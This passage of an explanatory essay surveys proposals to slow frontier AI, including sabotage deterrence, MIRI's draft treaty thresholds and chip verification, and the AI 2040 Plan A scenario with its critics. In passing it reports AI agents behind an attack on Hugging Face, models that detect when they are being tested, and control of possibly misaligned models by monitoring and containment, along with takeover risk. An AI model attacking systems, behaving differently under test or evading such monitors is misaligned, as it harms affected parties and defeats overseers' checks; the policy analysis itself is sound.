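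The model covers a single round of decisions. In reality, the two countries would deal with each other repeatedly, which could make cooperation easier, but false alarms could make it harder. The model's most reliable result is the direction of change. If a paused country's rival keeps adding computing power, a secret programme will catch up faster the later it starts, even if the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

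### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rather rely on a threat than on an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by corrupting a training run and, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. Because every state could expect sabotage, none would make such a bid.

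Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium treaty without verification "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Under MAIM, a state can act on its own intelligence without the other side's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, threats of sabotage will exist with or without a treaty, and governments can only choose how orderly to make them.

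Sabotage also depends on knowing what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder for states than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a breakthrough in a company's research may not be. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company. The threat of sabotage fails if the service misses a breakout, and a false alarm may start a war.

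*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence through sabotage conflicts with the strong security that many supporters of a slowdown want. Christiano, for example, wants much stronger security before he would trust companies with more capable models. The leading projects would have to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that if projects became very hard to sabotage by stealth, only the threat of a missile attack would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that deterrence would slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect their system of deterrence to last for decades either.

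A threat deters a rival only if the rival also believes complying will keep it safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes this point from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. If China expected the United States to attack its data centres whatever China did, it would have little reason to hold back. A speculative remedy is for the United States to build AI systems or weapons that automatically degrade if it breaks its promise of restraint. But it could secretly build others that don't degrade, so the promise would still need to be verified.

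Agreements are also vulnerable because governments may not respond to cheating even when they see it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often avoids confronting violations to protect the diplomatic process, and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. In Gan's example, a country that finds its rival cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But a president who had staked a career on the treaty might wait, particularly if the evidence was ambiguous. If the rival expected the president to wait, monitoring would not deter it from cheating.

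A threat of sabotage could make an agreement more stable. In the payoff table, a country caught cheating still gets 1.0 from the race that follows. If sabotage reduced this to 0.5, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 26%. *AI 2040: Plan A* includes a related threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. An agreement could also make a mistaken attack less likely, because inspectors would give each side better evidence of what the other was doing. But the inspectors would also learn where an attack would do the most damage, which could give even a country that meant to comply a good reason to keep them out.

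## What a treaty would limit and how compliance would be checked

Inspectors can only enforce a limit on something they can observe. Nobody can observe the danger from advanced AI directly, so governments have to limit a proxy for it. This could be the compute used to train a model, the total number of AI chips, the measured capability of models, the topics researchers may study, or the use of AI to build more AI.

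*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, combines several of these limits in a draft treaty of 15 articles. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have. The paper also appeared in the proceedings of a conference in July 2026.

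### Five possible limits

| What the treaty limits | How well it tracks danger | How easily others can observe it | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train one model | Fairly well at first, then worse as methods improve | Fairly easily in known data centres | New large models, whether safe or not |
| Total AI chips | Loosely, because most uses of chips are harmless | Easily for new chips, less so for those already sold | Wider use of today's AI as well as new models |
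| Measured capability | Best, if the tests are good | Only by testing a model that already exists | Only the models that fail |
| Research topics | Well, because better methods make every chip more powerful | Poorly, because a small team needs little equipment | Some scientific freedom, and cheaper models |
| Use of AI to build AI | Well, if the main worry is recursive self-improvement | Poorly, because it resembles ordinary programming | Faster AI research |

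*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured in computing operations (FLOP). More compute tends to produce more capable models, but this is a pattern in past results that may not always hold, so compute is only a rough guide to risk.

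A limit on capability would more directly address what people fear, and MIRI would prefer one. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so tests can catch a dangerous model only after it has been made. The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's wording can change the results significantly, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A high score can also mislead, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, can detect when they are being tested.

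Limiting all chips would be much blunter. If countries dismantled their AI chips and chip factories, a government that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others a very long response window. Dismantling would also prevent the build-up of compute that shortens the window in Gan's model. But everyone would lose the AI they use now. MIRI's proposal would keep the chips and monitor them, with an option to cap annual chip production.

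The last two limits are the hardest to check. A few people with ordinary computers could invent a better training method, and from outside the data centre, a model designing its successor looks much like one writing software for a bank.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft starts with the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about other countries, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would therefore lead a coalition, offering other states security and access to AI for joining and imposing sanctions on those that refused. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has an awkward diplomatic status. MIRI suggests an arrangement similar to the one under which Taiwan already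 accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer would need permission before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban on further training of models that existed before the treaty starts at 10²³ FLOP. Many of those models are already free to download and nobody can recall them, but governments could still prevent large modifications.

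Suppose that a university trains a model on 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that MIRI uses as its unit of computing power. Under MIRI's assumptions, each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the size of the run is

1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × seconds of training

Five days is 432,000 seconds, so the run totals about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how the draft would treat this run and three others on the same chips.

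| Length of run | FLOP | A new model | Further training of an old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7.1 × 10²¹ | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²² | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| 5 days | 4.3 × 10²³ | Permission needed | Banned |
| 12 days | 1.03 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The university would have to keep its 1,000 chips in a monitored data centre, whatever it used them for. The draft requires this for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with 16 H100s could train a small model unobserved, reaching 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban.

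The ban starts well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵, the first of them GPT-4. Companies could keep running these models but could not train new ones on that scale. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP only as the point at which a model counts as a systemic risk. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that include an outright ban set thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, so at least some of them must be badly wrong. MIRI describes its own thresholds as guesses, and set them low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

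The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the university's 12-day run produced a model that could only read X-rays, the body might allow the run. But officials would face the problem described earlier with tool AI, that a narrow system can become general one addition at a time.

### How better algorithms erode the limits

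Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In the past, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen to about a third each year. At that rate it falls to a hundredth in

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the most the draft normally allows, would then take only 10²². Anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without asking permission. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

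Officials could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. MIRI doubts that this would be possible and thinks it would be wrong even if it were. It proposes restricting the research itself. The draft's restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across many sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. They would still encourage research on uses such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

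MIRI thinks governments could keep track of the people who develop advanced AI. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview researchers and follow where they work, and the treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum. There are precedents in the control of nuclear weapons. Under a 1946 law, the United States treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even a private citizen. In the 1990s an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But nuclear weapons also need uranium or plutonium, while a new training method may need only a few people and some ordinary computers. MIRI admits that small secret projects would be hard to find.

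In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to help much with building superintelligence, so its draft treaty concentrated on stopping people from training new ones. In its November 2026 review of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI's work on AI research, which makes MIRI's judgement look out of date. MIRI had warned that once models could do much of this research, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, and that this would require more intrusive monitoring. A treaty negotiated now would probably have to include those controls, but checking what a model is used for is among the least developed parts of verification.

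### Which checks are possible today

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to track new chips from the factory, find existing chips, and make sure nobody uses known chips for anything forbidden.

| Task | What exists today | What needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | A small number of chip factories, plus sales and customs records | An international register that all sides trust |
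| Find existing chips | Satellite images, company records and intelligence, which reveal most large data centres | Ways to find small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Check how people use chips | Inspectors on site, cameras, and the option of switching chips off | Secure chips that report their own use, and proof of what a company trained that doesn't reveal its secrets |
| Check research | Interviews and whistleblowers | A reliable way to detect a small secret team |

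New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a few sites. China is building its own supply chain, so production may not stay this concentrated.

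Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI, which uses only public information, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres. It looked only for large sites, and an intelligence agency could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the other chips are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone.

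Satellites can usually find a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government were trying to hide a data centre, nobody could rule out a secret site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed used in the university example, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit in just over a day. In a year they could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the limit. So satellite searches alone could not enforce the ban. MIRI relies on combining them with sales records, inspections and informants, who could include anyone who helps build or run a secret data centre.

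Better algorithms also make the search harder. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling to a third each year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. The equipment for 100 chips fits into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail first. They add that their figure for satellites rests on a single analysis of public data. They also considered only technical feasibility, not legal and political obstacles, which could matter sooner.

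A treaty is easier to enforce at known data centres, because inspectors can shut down any chips they can't check. But shutting them down would also end a useful service if they answer customers' questions. Inspectors could instead keep the data centre open and allow only slow connections between chips, because training currently requires much faster connections than answering questions does. New ways of training over slow connections would defeat this method, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on them.

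Chips might eventually be able to report how they are used, which would reduce the number of inspectors needed on site. MIRI cites an estimate that reporting mechanisms able to withstand tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones could be ready within months. Adding them to existing chips could take another year or two. Until then, the treaty would depend on inspectors with continuous access. This is expensive, and in Gan's model two countries choose to race if monitoring costs too much.

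### Who decides, and who enforces

A technical body would run the inspections, keep the register of chips and update the thresholds. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to anything it did.

This arrangement makes it more likely that China and the United States would both join, but it makes the treaty weakest in the two countries where it matters most. A country that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice. But the council has to approve it unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Foreign inspectors might also check military and intelligence data centres less closely, which would protect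 legitimate secrets but reduce access to the organisations best able to hide a forbidden project.

If diplomacy and sanctions fail, the draft lets any member act alone on credible evidence, first with measures such as cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with military strikes on AI hardware. The council would review the action afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike, but that promise is hard to believe from a country with nuclear weapons. Between the two leading members, the draft therefore depends on much the same threat of sabotage as MAIM.

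A country could leave with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to give up its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it could still face strikes afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A superpower that had decided to leave would probably refuse to give up or disable this hardware first, so the notice period would mainly warn the other members.

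### The costs MIRI concedes

MIRI accepts that under the draft treaty the world would lose some beneficial AI, governments could abuse their new powers, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer. Companies would lose heavily because the treaty would probably forbid much of the training and research they now pay for. Shareholders who invested because they expected better models would lose money too.

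It argues that these downsides are worth accepting because racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. It calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. That comparison doesn't justify a long halt by itself. In the earlier decision tree, which used invented numbers, building now was slightly better than waiting if the risk was 10%, even though the tree assumed a much shorter delay than the decades MIRI has in mind. To favour a long halt at 10%, a person has to care about more than the people now alive, or think the delay would do them little harm. But MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, and a halt is much easier to defend at that level of risk.

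The same belief explains why MIRI would give up the American lead. If superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who built it, building it first would not protect the United States. Someone who expects American companies to control what they build does not have this reason to give up the lead.

MIRI admits that a treaty carries authoritarian risk, because a government could misuse a system that concentrates chips in a few places and tracks researchers. It answers that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with few checks on their power. It proposes keeping governments' new powers narrow and transparent and sharing control among countries. MIRI's comparison assumes that the people who build a superintelligence can control it, which MIRI thinks is unlikely with present methods, while the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty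 took effect.

Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors could study training data only under supervision and could not take any away, to limit leaks. But they would still remember what they saw, and Coe and Vaynman showed that fear of what inspectors might learn can be enough to prevent an agreement.

### Stopping only after a failed audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic "conditional AI safety treaty". It also has a training threshold, but a developer that crossed it could continue as long as it passed its audits. Public AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would check the company's security and how it manages risk. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make sure development stopped.

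The university's 12-day run would be illegal under MIRI's draft. Under the conditional treaty, it could go ahead if it fell below the threshold or if the model passed. Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to set that threshold. Their treaty would sacrifice fewer benefits and is close to what Amodei means by pacing. It also builds on existing practice, since the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

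The conditional treaty's weakness is that it depends on audits, which can't yet show that a model is safe. The institutes could instead require a company to make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below an agreed level, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator's goal for a new reactor is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Stopping every model whose safety couldn't be demonstrated would make the conditional treaty almost as strict as MIRI's, while stopping only those shown to be dangerous might let other dangerous models through.

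National rivalry would make the audits harder to trust. Companies and governments are unlikely to give foreign officials full access to their best models, so each country's institute would mostly audit its own companies. China would have to trust an American institute's approval of an American model, and the United States would have to trust Chinese audits of Chinese models. Counting chips is easier to do jointly because the two countries can agree on a count without agreeing on how dangerous the models are.

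An audit also comes after at least part of the training, when there is already a model to steal. Christiano worries about this situation, and the conditional treaty addresses it with security audits rather than by preventing the model from being built. Those audits could start sooner than most of the treaty, because other industries already use them. The conditional treaty also needs a way to find large training runs, so the same chip register and many of the same inspections could serve either agreement.

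## Plan A: a slowdown to 2040 and its critics

Under MIRI's draft treaty, AI would stay near its present level, possibly for decades, and people would go without the benefits stronger systems could have brought. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the fullest attempt to slow AI down while keeping most of those benefits. It is a year-by-year scenario of an agreement between the United States and China. Unlike the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, and one member of the team has said the plan probably won't happen.

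In the story, developers would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the agreement delays it until 2040. The American government makes only wise decisions, because the authors wanted to show the best course it could take. Other governments behave as the authors would expect in real life, and obstruct the United States when doing so benefits them. The scenario can therefore test whether China has reasons to join and comply, but it can't show that an American president would propose the agreement or keep to it.

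### From 2029 to 2040

In Plan A, a series of alarming incidents in the late 2020s convinces Washington that it can't control AI while the race with China continues. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029. New training runs stop for about six months while governments declare their chips and negotiate the rules. Companies then resume training under a limit on how capable their models may be, which the two governments raise together. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

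By 2035 the best models match top human experts, and the governments keep the limit on capabilities at that level. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people could probably still control such models, even ones with the wrong goals, by keeping them inside secured data centres, having models from other companies and countries watch them, and investigating anything suspicious. These methods would not work on a superintelligence.

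During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that this work has succeeded, governments give aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, while human leaders continue to set policy. The aligned systems then start building superintelligence. Alexander says this last step comes so soon only to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advise it.

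Bostrom also recommends moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing. But he would have researchers study the system they are about to launch, while in Plan A they study a weaker one. If Irving is right about a "phase shift" beyond human intelligence, some of what they learn from the weaker system may not apply to its successors.

Plan A may also start too late. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors listed in Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, made a prediction of that year's speed-up in AI research that now looks too low. The team would prefer to start earlier, partly because a secret project is much more dangerous if AI can already do most AI research when the agreement begins.

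### Finding the chips

The governments first tell the few companies that design and make chips to sell new ones only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to the factories. They then trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, and move them to licensed sites that both countries can audit.

Plan A forecasts that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way, though nobody has attempted such a search. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic, estimating that about 5% of frontier AI chips would go untraced today.

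Even 1.5% would equal about 3 million H100s, because the world in the scenario starts 2029 with computing power equal to about 200 million. The authors reply that a secret project would still be too small to win. One of them writes in Zvi's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the expert-level models that the deal allows for its research, because monitors would probably notice. According to Alexander, they calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in capability once AI systems do the work of improving AI.

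Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, discussed the cost of monitoring on a podcast in August. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The technology isn't ready yet, but Alexander thinks it could be in one to two years, sooner than the estimate MIRI cites for tamper-resistant chips.

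### Open research, secret weights

The most unusual rule in Plan A is total research transparency. Companies would have to publish nearly everything they learn about making AI, including code, training methods and experiments. They would withhold the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and some of the training data. Anyone who obtained the weights could remove the model's safeguards and run the model in secret.

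The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the team, describes two kinds of data centre. One kind only runs approved models for customers, and much of its ordinary use can stay private. The other is for training and experiments, and American and Chinese auditors make sure companies log what they do there. Outsiders can request almost any of these records and can buy computing time to run their own experiments on the newest models.

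To prevent theft of model weights, operators limit the data leaving a research site to about 1 megabyte a second and publish a copy of all of it. At that speed, a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take 23 days to leak if a thief controlled the whole connection. Alexander writes that a leak would take decades, but that is true only of models hundreds of times larger. For a smaller model, the public copy may be better protection than the speed limit, because someone could notice the theft.

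Open research is meant to improve the rules and reduce companies' incentive to race. Officials deciding when to raise the ceiling would otherwise depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate. If research were open, rival companies and academics could check the same evidence. A company would also gain less from a risky discovery, such as a way for models to reason more efficiently in a form people can't read, because its rivals would copy the published method at once. But a company might still profit from being first. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, a co-author, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation.

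Secret projects could also read the published research. The team guesses that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to them. It estimates 47% if auditors released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. The team calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. They accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. MIRI would instead monitor or ban much of this research.

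### Placing data centres within the rival's reach

In Plan A, AI improves mostly because companies get more chips, which inspectors can guard more easily than ideas. But if the agreement collapsed, both countries would return to the race with far more compute than they had before it. Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address this risk.

The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. The American chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted messages, and the Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If the agreement ended, the United States would destroy its chips in Mongolia to keep China from capturing them, because American forces could not defend Mongolia against China. China would do the same in Canada. Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips outside the other's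 reach, to restore roughly the balance of power that existed before the agreement.

Under MAIM, the deterrence by sabotage described earlier, each state has to find and attack projects that its rival is trying to protect. Under Plan A, the two states agree on the targets in advance, which makes an attack easier. Both governments would have to place some of their most valuable property where an enemy could destroy it, and persuade voters or party officials that this made the country safer.

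### The benefits during the slowdown

People could use approved models throughout, though new training would halt at the start. In the scenario, expert-level systems cure various diseases, and economic growth passes 100% a year. Alexander thinks this slow path would be faster than most technology enthusiasts hope for. He imagines they would welcome a cure for cancer by 2050, and compares that with a cure by 2035 under Plan A. If he is right, much of the medicine that Bostrom cites as a reason to hurry would arrive before superintelligence does.

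Growth this fast could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to the Chinese within ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-run industry to special zones that foreign inspectors can visit, and they limit growth in the production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. According to passages quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States may have 80 million robots in 2032 and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, 25 times the world's total three years earlier. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

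AI can soon do most white-collar jobs. Americans then receive a citizen's dividend, a regular payment from the wealth AI creates. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

These amounts come from Plan A's economic model and depend on extreme assumptions. The dividend is tied to compute, but it grows 64-fold in two years, while the scenario's stock of compute grows only about eightfold. The rest presumably comes from steep falls in the price of almost everything else. A member of the Plan A team acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay near its current 3% a year. Seb Krier, a critic of the plan, lists several beliefs behind it, including extremely fast adoption and explosive growth very soon. A commenter on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* points out that a person can expect superintelligence without holding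 all of these beliefs.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, people would receive far less in the 2030s than the scenario describes. Alexander concedes that if the world is heading only for some useful gadgets in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters. If growth were slow, the agreement could still reduce the danger, but voters would be harder to persuade without the dividend.

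### Davidson's "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson thinks Plan A could make a later disaster much worse. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the new chips to dry wood that people pile up inside a city after stopping a fire at its gates. The wood helps them study fire, but if the fire gets in, it will spread much faster.

Davidson's figures come from Plan A's authors. Compute grows about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total, and about 100-fold again by 2040. They estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases therefore make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and four make it 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600.

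The result depends heavily on the factor of five. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, or a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase. The table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's compute.

| Year in which the agreement collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion, using the authors' factor of 5 | Length, using Gan's assumption |
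|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 3.7 days |

Even with Gan's milder assumption, governments would have only days to respond to a collapse in 2040. Anyone who cheated could move even faster by using the published techniques that the agreement had banned. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to try. Each government might then break the agreement out of fear that another was about to.

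How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion at its original speed would almost certainly kill everyone, making it 100 times faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent, because it would remove the shortage.

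### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Plan A acknowledges this problem and therefore relies on destroying compute if the agreement fails. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors would need to detect it within hours. Otherwise the violator could copy its models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres, and would then lead the race to rebuild.

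He also doubts that the other side could destroy the chips fast enough. A country that planned to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism first, then fly in troops to protect its data centres. Keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres might help, but this would be harder to arrange if a third power, such as Europe, reached the frontier. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country alone could stop Europe, and China and Europe could cheat together.

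Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to destroy each other's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. The same logic would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since the United States would then destroy China's. Such restraint is the goal of nuclear deterrence, but it would undermine Plan A, which depends on each side believing that the other will attack.

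In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%. If China caught the United States cheating that year and both countries destroyed all their compute except their reserves, the American share would rise to 80% and the Chinese share would fall to 8%. China might prefer to race rather than lose most of its compute and fall further behind a rival that was already ahead.

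Destroying the data centres might not be enough either, because the cheat could quickly rebuild them with its chip factories and robots. Those would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against an order to destroy them would be far greater. He mentions, as a possible fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of the world's industry.

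### Hardware or software

Davidson leans towards the opposite design, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be much less compute available for an intelligence explosion, so the agreement's failure would do less damage.

His main reason is that this choice is easier to reverse. If software turns out to be the more dangerous route, governments can allow more chips later. If they build the chips first and then find that they can't reliably detect cheating, they have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories, whose owners will resist.

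Plan A gives two good arguments for adding hardware. Companies with plenty of compute can more easily accept the "safety tax" of keeping their models' reasoning readable. Better software also leaks to secret projects, while chips generally don't. Davidson accepts both arguments. He suggests favouring algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute, and designing legal software to run badly on the chips that secret projects are likely to have. He isn't sure which route is safer.

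The disagreement over Plan A is narrower than it first appears. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen thinks that building more data centres is wise only if rapid growth has large advantages and both monitoring and the threat to destroy compute are reliable. Davidson has given strong reasons to doubt that the threat is reliable. A member of the Plan A team has acknowledged that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than the plan's limits on algorithms, and wants to see a full scenario based on compute limits. Until someone shows that governments can and will destroy the data centres, it seems safer to build fewer of them.

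Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, proposed going further by dismantling the chip factories and their equipment. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to revive a failed agreement. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make secret projects more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage under Plan A, where there would be billions of chips, but could be decisive if nobody else had any.

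### What China gains

China is well behind the United States in compute. Under Plan A it nearly catches up, and open research gives it the best American algorithms. Davidson fears that if the agreement then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China could win the race and its leader could become a global dictator. If both sides did destroy them, China would again be well behind in compute but would keep the algorithms. He still thinks Plan A reduces the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the danger of Chinese domination.

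Plan A expects China to sign partly because it is losing, and an enforced tie would be better for it than defeat. But an American president would have to give up a lead to accept the same tie. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that most attract Beijing, and that Beijing would see an agreement protecting the American lead as a way to contain China.

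An American government might accept the tie if it believed, as MIRI does, that superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who built it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that loss of control was more likely than not if the race continued. A president who agreed would be giving up a lead in a race that would probably end in loss of control anyway, while one who thought the risk was 5% would be giving up much more.

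### Collapse or secret cheating

Davidson's objection concerns what happens after a slowdown collapses, which the authors consider more likely than a successful secret project. The team member whose estimates for three kinds of slowdown appeared earlier uses a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or weakens seriously within ten years. He puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the legal ones, or comes close enough to force them to act, at around 20%. He thinks a breakdown would turn out slightly better than a successful secret project, but is still the greater danger because it is more likely.

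This ranking explains much of Plan A. Publishing research helps secret projects, but Plan A supports it in the hope of better rules and an agreement less likely to fail. Plan A also opposes halting AI completely for decades, partly out of doubt that the agreement would survive that long.

The same person's most optimistic estimate, a 95% chance of a great future, applies to a ten-year slowdown that follows the scenario. He gave 20% with no slowdown. If half of all attempts fail, as his 50% estimate implies, and leave the world no better off than if it had never slowed down, the average falls to about 58%. If Davidson is right that a failure is worse than that, the average is lower still. But even if every failure were fatal, it would be about 48%, more than twice the 20% for no slowdown. On these numbers, "dry tinder" is a good reason to change Plan A but not to prefer the race. The numbers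 are one person's guesses, though, and someone who gave a future without a slowdown a 60% chance of going well would prefer the race if they expected every failure to be fatal.

### The people who have to act on the evidence

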